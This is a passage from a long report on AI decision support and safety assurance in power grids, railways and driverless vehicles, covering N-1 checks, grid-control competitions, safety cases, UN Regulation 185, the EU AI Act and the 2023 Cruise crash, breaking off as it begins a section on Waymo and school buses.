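When a line approaches its limit, operators can pay power stations to produce more or less, or they can reconfigure a substation at almost no cost. Lines connect at a substation through metal conductors called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars splits the substation in two and changes how power divides among the lines. Ten configurations at each of nine substations would give a billion combinations, so operators need software to search them.

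*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that leaves the decision to the operator. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. Monitoring software compares the state of the grid with its limits and looks for unexpected events, such as the loss of a line.
2. The AI proposes several switching actions.
3. A physics simulation calculates how each action would change the flows.
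4. The operator compares the results and confirms one action or none.
5. The control system carries out the action, and monitoring continues from the new state.

The simulation must also apply the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a transformer. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that includes this check and produces recommendations in less than a second on a simulated grid.

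Suppose three lines supply a city that uses 180 megawatts (MW), 70 in the east and 110 in the west. Line A conducts twice as well as B or C, so it carries half the power, or 90 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit. The AI proposes splitting the city's substation so that A supplies only the east, and B and C supply only the west.

| Situation | Line A (limit 80 MW) | Line B (limit 100 MW) | Line C (limit 100 MW) |
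|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| After the split | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| After the split, A fails | – | 55 | 55 |
| After the split, B fails | 70 | – | 110 |

The split relieves A while every line is working. But if A fails, the east has no supply, and if B fails, C is overloaded and disconnects as well. The split therefore fails N-1, and the operator should refuse it. If the substation were left unsplit and a power station inside the city supplied 60 MW, the three lines would carry 60, 30 and 30 MW. Losing B would then raise the load on A to exactly 80 MW, so this plan passes, but the operator has to pay for it.

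Engineers can write a formula to check that no power line exceeds its limit, and the check works equally well whether a neural network or a person proposed the action. The driverless train's obstacle detector has no comparable check, because nobody can write a formula for whether a person is on the track.

However, the check depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) surveyed tools for choosing grid configurations. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* reports that the fast approximation most of these tools use is typically within 1–2% of a full calculation but can be off by up to 25%. NESO also found no tool that handles overloads, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. An action that passes the N-1 check may still fail if a storm takes out two lines at once.

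The AI and the simulation can also fail from the same cause, because they use the same measurements. If a faulty or falsified reading showed the city's demand as 180 MW when it was 200 MW, the plan that passed would leave A with 93 MW after B was lost.

Some researchers want to replace the simulation itself. In POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes models that learn how a grid responds, rather than solving each scenario from scratch, and run up to a thousand times faster. He points out that operators now evaluate only a handful of possible scenarios, so the extra speed could reveal dangers they miss. But if such a model also made the final N-1 check, one trained model would be checking another. It would be safer to let the learned model narrow down the options and have a physics simulation test the remaining ones against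 the failure of each individual grid component.

Separate checks by neighbouring operators may not be enough. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which overall performance began to decline as more grid operators used AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those with it. An action can pass an N-1 check that assumes the neighbouring grid stays as it is, then fail because the neighbour acts at the same time.

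### Grid-control competitions

Much of the research on learned grid control comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions launched by the French grid operator RTE and its partners, in which entrants write programs to keep a simulated grid running. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first round, in which the programs acted every five minutes over several simulated days. The organisers tested them on ten secret scenarios, and the programs that used reinforcement learning (trial and error) did best. Under the zero-failure rule, surviving all ten would show only that a program fails in fewer than about 26% of such scenarios.

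Later rounds were harder. The grid grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One 2020 competition tested how entries handled unplanned outages in one track and unfamiliar patterns of supply and demand in the other. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that four of the top five entries in each track combined machine learning with simulation.

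*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the most successful programs also tend to intervene only when the grid is in danger, and that an advanced expert system, which relies on knowledge people have written down, came second in 2021. The competition results therefore support using learned components alongside simulation and expert rules. They provide less evidence about a neural network acting alone.

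None of this shows how the programs would perform on a live grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) warns that many approaches are partly tuned to the competition. Researchers also still use the small 2019 grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tests its program on 14 substations, using about 100 simulated periods kept out of training, each covering 28 days in five-minute steps. That is a much better test than ten scenarios, but a national grid has thousands of connection points, and its operators cannot reset it after a mistake.

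### What control rooms use

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has put a tool called GridOptions into a control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in an area with many new solar parks. Each evening, it shows operators several plans for configuring the substations the next day, with the N-1 results for each plan. It excludes any configuration that leaves a busbar with fewer than two lines, so it would not have offered the split in the three-line example.

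The developers chose a fixed shortlist of plans, which they update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Each evening the tool tests the shortlist against the next day's forecast. The developers decided against generating new plans every day because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans each evening. The shortlist gives operators time to question a plan before they need it, but it leaves out some better plans.

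Viebahn and colleagues report that, in load calculations, simple plans can reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They leave a detailed analysis over many congested days to a later article. The first version of GridOptions contains no trained model. It searches for plans with conventional physics and optimisation, and its developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up. GridOptions is therefore good evidence about how to introduce automated advice, but not about how reliable advice from a trained model is.

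NESO found that 13 grid operators had tools of this general kind partly in operation, mostly for planning hours or days ahead. One in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs. That saving comes from live use, but it doesn't show how often the tool recommended something unsafe. Only a handful of operators had begun to introduce machine learning.

Work in the United States was still exploratory in 2026. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon planned to test AI tools in the laboratory's operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Khan (2026) reports in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that in October the grid operator PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its work.

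### One framework for grids, trains and aircraft

AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic together. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out three ways to divide the work:

- The AI gathers information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action.
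- The AI and the person can both decide and act, and each keeps the other informed.
- The AI performs whole tasks, while the person coordinates them and takes over if something fails.

GridOptions uses only the first arrangement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include Viebahn, want it to be shown to be reliable before it moves further. They say it still lacks measures of uncertainty and robustness. They favour showing operators the evidence for and against several options, because a single recommendation that they can only accept or reject encourages them to trust it too much or too little. Their reasoning fits the research on automation bias, but the paper proposes a framework and reports no trial of it.

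Mistakes are less dangerous in rail traffic control than in grid control. Conventional signalling keeps trains apart whatever route a dispatcher or an AI requests, so a bad decision usually causes a delay instead of a collision. The delay can still spread. If two trains end up facing each other on a single track, one has to reverse, and the trains queuing behind it may block the next junction. Researchers use simulators such as Flatland to test learned methods for rerouting trains. In air traffic, some tools give advice up to seven days before a flight, when people have plenty of time to review it.

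Operators have much less time to act once a failure starts to spread. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI trained on normal variation is least dependable in a cascading failure, which may resemble nothing in its training data. They would allow full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, but require human approval to reconfigure the grid or restore service. They acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair people in a crisis, so an approval step helps only if the operator has a tested procedure to fall back on.

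### Security agencies' advice on operational technology

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk.

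The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also advise operators to set performance thresholds below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. Under their advice, staff should stay practised in working without the AI and be able to check its output against other sensors.

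Manual fallback becomes harder as an AI tool becomes more useful. One aim of GridOptions is to make room for new customers on existing lines. Suppose such a tool allows a grid to carry 10% more power, so the operator connects new solar parks. If the tool fails on a sunny day, manual methods may no longer be enough, and the operator would have to disconnect some of the parks. Operators therefore need to test fallback plans against the current grid, and again whenever its load grows.

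The agencies worry about both data theft and tampering. Stolen network diagrams and safety settings help an attacker plan, and corrupted training data can produce a model that gives bad advice. The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A maintenance tool can work well this way, but an AI that issues commands needs a path into the control network, which an attacker could also try to use.

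The guidance is firmest on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which it concludes "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can invent plausible but false information, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Their reasoning is also hard to audit, and the agencies consider it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for this setting.

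A language model can reasonably propose switching plans if a simulation decides whether they are safe, since an N-1 check would reject an invented plan that overloads a line. But no simulation checks whether a summary of 200 alarms leaves out the important one. If it does, the operator would decide on the basis of misleading information, even though the model had formally made no decision.

### Ports, warehouses and driverless trucks

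Automated ports and warehouses protect people mainly by controlling the surroundings. At a container terminal, driverless vehicles can work in a fenced yard where opening a gate stops them. Warehouse robots that share the floor with people move slowly and carry certified laser scanners, which stop the robot if anyone enters a zone ahead. A trained model may still choose routes or recognise parcels, but a mistake there sends a parcel to the wrong place without affecting the scanner.

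These protections have gaps. A scanner near the floor may not detect a load sticking out from a shelf, and a fence does not protect a mechanic who has to work inside it. But the safety function has few parts, and engineers can examine each one with conventional methods.

The same approach cannot work at motorway speed. With illustrative values, a robot moving at 2 metres per second that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in 2.6 metres. Certified scanners typically protect a zone of less than 10 metres, which is ample for the robot, but a truck at 65 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres. At these speeds, a fully loaded American truck of 36 tonnes also has about 15,000 times the kinetic energy of a half-tonne robot.

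A driverless truck cannot brake for everything within 120 metres, because other vehicles are nearly always that close. Its software has to distinguish a stationary car from a bridge and predict whether the van alongside will change lanes. Trained models do much of this, so the safety claim depends on how rarely they fail. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, therefore has to provide its own statistical evidence, which a warehouse operator does not need to do.

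A driverless truck that carries containers from a port to a distribution centre needs both kinds of evidence. Inside the port, a gate and a low speed limit can provide most of the protection, but on the road outside, the truck has to detect people and vehicles on its own.

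## Safety cases and regulatory approval

A company that wants to run a driverless truck or train collects hazard analyses, data records, test results and operating figures, which different teams produce for different purposes. An authority then has to decide whether this material shows that the vehicle is safe. Regulators increasingly ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

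### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases spread through British industry after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators had mainly followed detailed rules, but after the fire they had to show the regulator why each installation was safe.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the train is acceptably safe on this line". Developers break it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report or the record of a review. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Readers who are given only test reports usually have to guess this explanation.

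Here is an illustrative fragment for the train's obstacle detector:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this line, the detector misses at most one in 10,000 of the people the train could have stopped for |
| Argument | A detector with a higher miss rate would probably have missed someone in 30,000 independent test encounters, and those encounters resemble the ones on the line |
| Evidence | A test report with no misses; a comparison of light, weather and distance with shadow-mode recordings from the line; a repeat of the test on the train's own computer |
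| Counter-argument | Only 40 people in the test were lying down, but people lying down make up 1% of encounters on the line, so there should have been about 300 |

A serious counter-argument is that a detector that misses one in 20 people lying down would still find all 40 about 13% of the time. Those misses alone would give it an overall miss rate of 5 in 10,000, five times the target.

The developers could answer by testing 600 encounters with dummies lying on the track. If the detector finds them all, they can claim at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 200. Those misses could still make up half the permitted total, so the developers would have to show that misses of everyone else make up no more than the other half, which requires about 60,000 encounters instead of 30,000. Or they could limit the claim to people who are upright. Another part of the safety case would then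 have to explain what protects people who are not, perhaps a fence or a lower speed, and a reviewer could check whether it did.

### What safe.trAIn could and could not show

Siemens and its partners tried to build such an argument for the obstacle detector in their safe.trAIn project, which ran from 2022 to 2024. They wrote and assessed an example safety case, limited to certain functions. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the method and its results.

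The project started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", meaning properties of AI that can make a system less safe and that ordinary safety methods handle badly. The safety case had to show that the developers had dealt with each one.

| Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | A documented process for defining and maintaining it |
| Poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design | Reviews and written records |
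| Too little transparency for the people concerned | Records covering the whole life of the system, and a user manual |
| Hardware problems | Tests on the target hardware, including processing time |
| Biased data; inaccurate labels; unrepresentative data; badly divided data sets | Measures of data quality |
| Over- or underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves, performance and robustness tests, evaluations of explanations |
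| Integration problems | Established practice for safety-critical software |
| Problems with data in operation | Test tracks or shadow mode |
| Synthetic data; corner cases; uncertainty; data drift | Not shown |
| Concept drift | Judged irrelevant |

A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test, so the developers first narrow it to the use in question. Fog and heavy rain, for instance, matter a great deal to a regional train but not to a vehicle inside a factory. The developers then write a "verifiable requirement", usually with a threshold. For example, it might require the detector's miss rate to stay below one in 10,000 in rain of 20 millimetres per hour.

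Choosing the threshold is difficult because the effect of a given share of wrong labels on the chance of hitting someone may be unknown. Experts therefore have to pick a number, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that railway specialists, safety engineers and AI specialists do this together. Software can produce much of the evidence automatically each time the model changes, but people still have to carry out reviews and interpret some of the measurements.

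The four concerns remain open for different reasons. For synthetic images, the project had a theoretical argument, and the literature offered ways to measure how far such images differ from real ones. But the project could not show that the difference was harmless, and Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has. For corner cases, developers would have to find the unusual situations within the ODD, show that the detector handles them, and have a monitor that reliably recognises unfamiliar scenes in service.

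The project did not address uncertainty, which would have meant limiting errors from noisy images, gaps in the training and unfamiliar surroundings, and monitoring for those errors in operation. Methods exist for data drift, a change over time in what the cameras record, but the project did not apply them to the train.

These gaps are more serious than four out of 22 suggests, because they all concern whether results from the test data will hold on the real line. The argument in the fragment above depends on those results holding.

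Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same image. The project assumed this would not happen, because people will look much the same throughout a train's life. That seems reasonable for people. New kinds of object will appear on the track, but those would count as data drift.

Zeller and Schnitzer criticise an earlier safety case for a pedestrian detector because it grew very large, even though the detector's operational design domain was very restricted, and still left readers unsure whether it was complete. Their own list of concerns has a similar weakness, since they do not claim that it is complete and advise developers to extend it for each use. Satisfying the 22 concerns also does not establish a miss rate, so a railway would still need the statistical test.

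### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Hazard analysis instead aims to find out how the system could cause harm.

The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years. When the manufacturer, BAE Systems, handed over its work, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% had no classification.

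Independent assessment is the usual remedy, and safe.trAIn's process requires it before a train enters service. But the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved BAE's reports without properly checking them. Assessors help only if they have the time, skill and authority to reject the case.

A second remedy is to require authors to list the reasons their own argument might fail, which specialists call defeaters. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, distinguishes three kinds. For the train, the first would attack the claim directly, such as a recording of a person the system failed to detect. The second would attack the evidence, for example by showing that the test labels were wrong. The third would dispute only the step from the evidence to the claim, as the counter-argument about people lying down does. Readers can then see which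 doubts the developers have answered and which remain.

Safety case authors can still choose defeaters that are easy to rebut, so someone else should add to the list. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, and suggested calling them "risk cases". Safe.trAIn's published account, which names four concerns the project could not resolve, is closer to that idea than a document that marks every concern as resolved.

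### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Road regulators have made the safety case central to approving driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the same rules under two treaties. The version under a 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote and backed the rules unanimously. Thirteen parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the other version, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

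Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies the regulation accepts approvals granted by other countries that apply it. The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, and each government decides how far to put the rules into its own law.

Both versions require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures through which it controls safety from design to retirement. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, show that its simulators are credible, fit a data recorder, and monitor and report on safety after approval. The safety case combines the evidence from all of these. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, the safety case must show that no unreasonable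 risk remains.

The rules contain few fixed pass-or-fail tests. The draft that Sidley analysed, for example, requires that the system's driving not cause a collision but sets no numerical performance limits. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring.

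This has a good technical justification, because a trained system can perform well on any short list of published tests and still fail in situations the list doesn't cover, and a manufacturer could tune its software to the list. However, two authorities can reach different conclusions from the same safety case. Britain has also found inconsistencies in the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement.

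Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and under the treaty it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. That would take 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the vote.

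A guidance document explains the rules and gives examples. The drafters submitted it to the World Forum's session of 16–20 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and had planned for the forum to adopt it there. The document adds no obligations, so authorities still have room to interpret the rules themselves, whether or not the forum formally adopts it.

The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan wants the group to consider end-to-end driving systems, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash when a single AI model handles the whole driving task. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell the same system to several car makers without repeating every assessment. However, the supplier might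 withhold information from the car makers, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

Even basic definitions are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records a proposal to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but it refers to a hypothetical driver whose performance cannot be measured.

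GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording for the guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to apply the phrase and requires them to explain their choice. They may compare the system with a reference driver, describe how a good driver behaves, or combine the two. The wording does not favour either approach. Manufacturers that use data on real drivers must select and interpret the data appropriately.

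The choice of reference driver can make a large difference. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs nearly 28 metres to stop, and would hit the child at about 22 km/h. An automated car that hit the child at the same speed would match that driver.

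A description of good behaviour might instead have a careful driver slow down beside parked vehicles. At 30 km/h, the same driver stops in about 13 metres and the child is unhurt. The first comparison starts when the danger appears, so it leaves out the most important decision, how fast to approach. An authority should therefore ask what a manufacturer's reference driver was doing in the seconds before each test begins.

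### The United States and Britain

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their new cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell them without prior federal approval. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. States decide whether a company may operate driverless cars, which is why California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

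The United States supports GTR 26, and NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft and on how it might relate to future domestic action. But Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" does not meet either requirement. NHTSA may instead include a chapter on safety cases in its voluntary guidance. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would clarify and expand the agency's powers.

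Federal rulemaking has dealt with more easily measured requirements. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal that would remove some requirements for manual controls in automated vehicles and set standards for optional cyan lamps that show other people that a vehicle has an automated driving system.

Self-certification lets companies start sooner, and Waymo's operating record is now among the best evidence on driverless cars. But self-certification also means that no federal official has to review the evidence for a new system before the public shares the road with it.

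Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, a vehicle needs ordinary technical approval and then a separate authorisation from the government, which must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", nearly the same phrase as in the UN rules.

The act also makes a named company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime. This helps protect a system based on safety cases, because an assessor can judge only the evidence the company hands over. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

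### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA already certifies aircraft and their systems before use and can approve AI through the same procedure, but it needs agreed criteria for judging a trained component. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", which covers learning assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote them in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

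The specifications are general, so a second proposal is to fit them into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. Applicants could then see which parts apply to, say, a runway detector.

EASA sets out its ideas in concept papers before turning them into rules. Issue 3, the June 2026 draft that added advanced automation and reinforcement learning, is non-binding guidance for applicants. This process is slow, but it lets the agency test its criteria on real projects while the rules can still change.

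### How the EU AI Act reaches transport and utilities

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight (Article 14). How these requirements apply to transport depends on the product.

For cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, the EU AI Act works almost entirely through sector law. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for these products, it has to take the act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. A train manufacturer will therefore have to meet whatever version of those requirements the Commission puts into railway law, rather than the requirements in the act itself.

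The act applies directly to some AI in infrastructure. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Rail traffic is not on that list, so an AI system that reroutes trains may not fall directly under the act, even though one that controls road signals can.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements:

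| AI system | How the act applies | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic and utilities | Directly | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products such as lifts and cable cars | Directly, alongside product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment | Through sector law | Depends on sector rules | Depends on sector rules |

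The Omnibus also redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

That exception matters for grid control, where a company might describe a trained model that recommends switching plans as a way to reduce congestion costs, which sounds like optimisation. If a bad plan could cut power to a hospital, the model should still count as a safety component. The company could argue that an independent N-1 check would stop the bad plan, and regulators will have to decide how much credit to give such safeguards.

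Member states can now also let developers of trains and other products covered by sector law test high-risk AI in real conditions before approval. The developer and the responsible authority must first agree on a test plan, and each state must notify the Commission of its framework before using it.

### Who checks the evidence

| Regime | Who checks before use |
|---|---|
| EU railways | An independent body assesses the risk work; the EU rail agency or a national authority authorises the train |
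| Road vehicles under UN Regulation 185 | One country's approval authority examines the safety case and the management system; the others recognise its approval |
| Road vehicles in the United States | The manufacturer certifies compliance with federal standards; some states also require permits |
| Road vehicles in Britain | An approval authority checks the vehicle; the government decides whether it can drive itself |
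| EU aviation | EASA or a national authority, depending on the product or service |
| Road traffic and utilities under the EU AI Act | Normally the provider itself; authorities can inspect later |

The arrangement in the last row is the weakest, because the people who assess the system also want to sell it. An electricity company that buys such a system can compensate by demanding the evidence and hiring its own assessor.

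Under Regulation 185, much depends on which authority grants the approval, because manufacturers can choose where to apply and other countries then accept the result. In January 2026 Switzerland asked the drafters whether the rules on an authority's competence also cover the countries that receive approvals, and Britain replied that they cover only the authority that grants the approval. A country with few AI specialists can therefore rely on a better-equipped one, but it also has to trust that country's judgement of a safety case for which the rules set no pass mark.

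## Incidents, monitoring and software updates after approval

An approval depends on predictions about how a system will behave in service. Manufacturers and authorities must then check whether those predictions hold and correct the system if they don't. Correcting a trained component usually means installing new software, which weakens some of the evidence behind the approval.

### From a logged event to a recall

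Monitoring starts with the on-board data recorder that the UN rules require. Engineers still have to decide which events should trigger a detailed recording. A Commission paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, counts near misses and risky behaviour as useful data. Truck makers and suppliers object that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger too many recordings.

The manufacturer screens these records, reports serious events and looks for their causes. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in its comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation 26, the counterpart to UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodically report wider trends.

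The United States already has a reporting duty, with fixed deadlines. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. For driverless cars, the deadlines are:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days after the company receives notice |
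| A less serious crash with property damage above $1,000, or below it if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object | The 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a crash in the first row | The 15th of the following month |

A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation of one, even from a news report it has not verified. It must also report a crash if its car allegedly contributed to it without touching anyone. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

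The order has gaps, however. Consumer Reports wants companies to report mileage, whether the car was outside its operational design domain (ODD), and whether remote staff were involved. NHTSA already asks about the ODD, but lets companies claim that the answer is confidential. The order also covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that runs a red light and hits nothing.

NHTSA staff review the reports alongside complaints and news coverage. They can open an investigation, demand documents and seek a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report within five working days. States can act sooner by suspending an operating permit.

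Under the UN rules, the authority that granted an approval can demand a correction or withdraw the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed amendments that would explicitly link monitoring findings to a review of the approval. It also wants measurable definitions of reportable events and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

Another dispute is whether a collision shows that an automated car has failed to meet the regulation's requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal to stop listing collisions as an example of such a failure, because some are unavoidable or not the car's fault. That is reasonable as far as blame is concerned, but manufacturers should still report these collisions, because investigators can establish the cause only afterwards and a car can respond badly to a crash it did not cause.

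### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a threshold, used to test whether a claim or assumption in the safety case still holds. Lagging indicators count harm, such as injuries, while leading indicators count events that come before harm, such as near misses.

The driverless train's safety case is based on an assumed rate of one obstacle per 1,000 train-hours. With 100 trains each running ten hours a day, the railway should therefore count about ten obstacles every ten days. It could set an alert for 18 or more in a ten-day period. If the assumed rate is right, about 1.4% of periods would trigger a false alert, or roughly one every two years. If the true rate doubles, each period has about a 70% chance of triggering the alert, so the railway would almost certainly get one within a month.

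If the encounter rate doubles, the permitted miss rate halves, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. A detector that only just met the old target would miss the new one, so the railway has to lower speeds, put up fences or improve the detector. If it relied on collisions to identify the problem, it would expect to wait about 14 years for the first one.

The railway can trust this indicator because it comes directly from the safety calculation. Indicators of risky driving need more evidence. The Commission paper in GlobalAutoRegs tested some on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both results are good, but the data came from human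 drivers, and a driverless car may crash when its following distance looks normal.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise later published Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024).

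The Cruise car braked but hit the woman at about 19 mph, then stopped. Its software registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. Its recall report estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was about 5% to 39%, so road experience was unlikely to reveal the fault in time.

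Hazard analysis should have identified the danger of pulling over after a crash, which is an unsafe control action if someone is under the car. Analysts who examined that command using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) would have had to ask when it should not be given. They could then have required the car to stay still until it had located everyone involved, and engineers could have tested that requirement on a closed track with a dummy. The rule would leave more cars blocking traffic after minor collisions, but that is a much smaller harm than moving a car with someone under it.

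Cruise also failed to disclose the crash properly. The day after it happened, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies and played, or tried to play, a video of it. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff intended to rely on the video to show what happened and did not mention the dragging, and that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too.

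California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports. In a separate criminal case, the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. A regulator that depends on a company's account needs penalties for incomplete reports and the right to obtain the original recordings.

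### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Documents from NHTSA, the Austin school district, Waymo and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) give this sequence:

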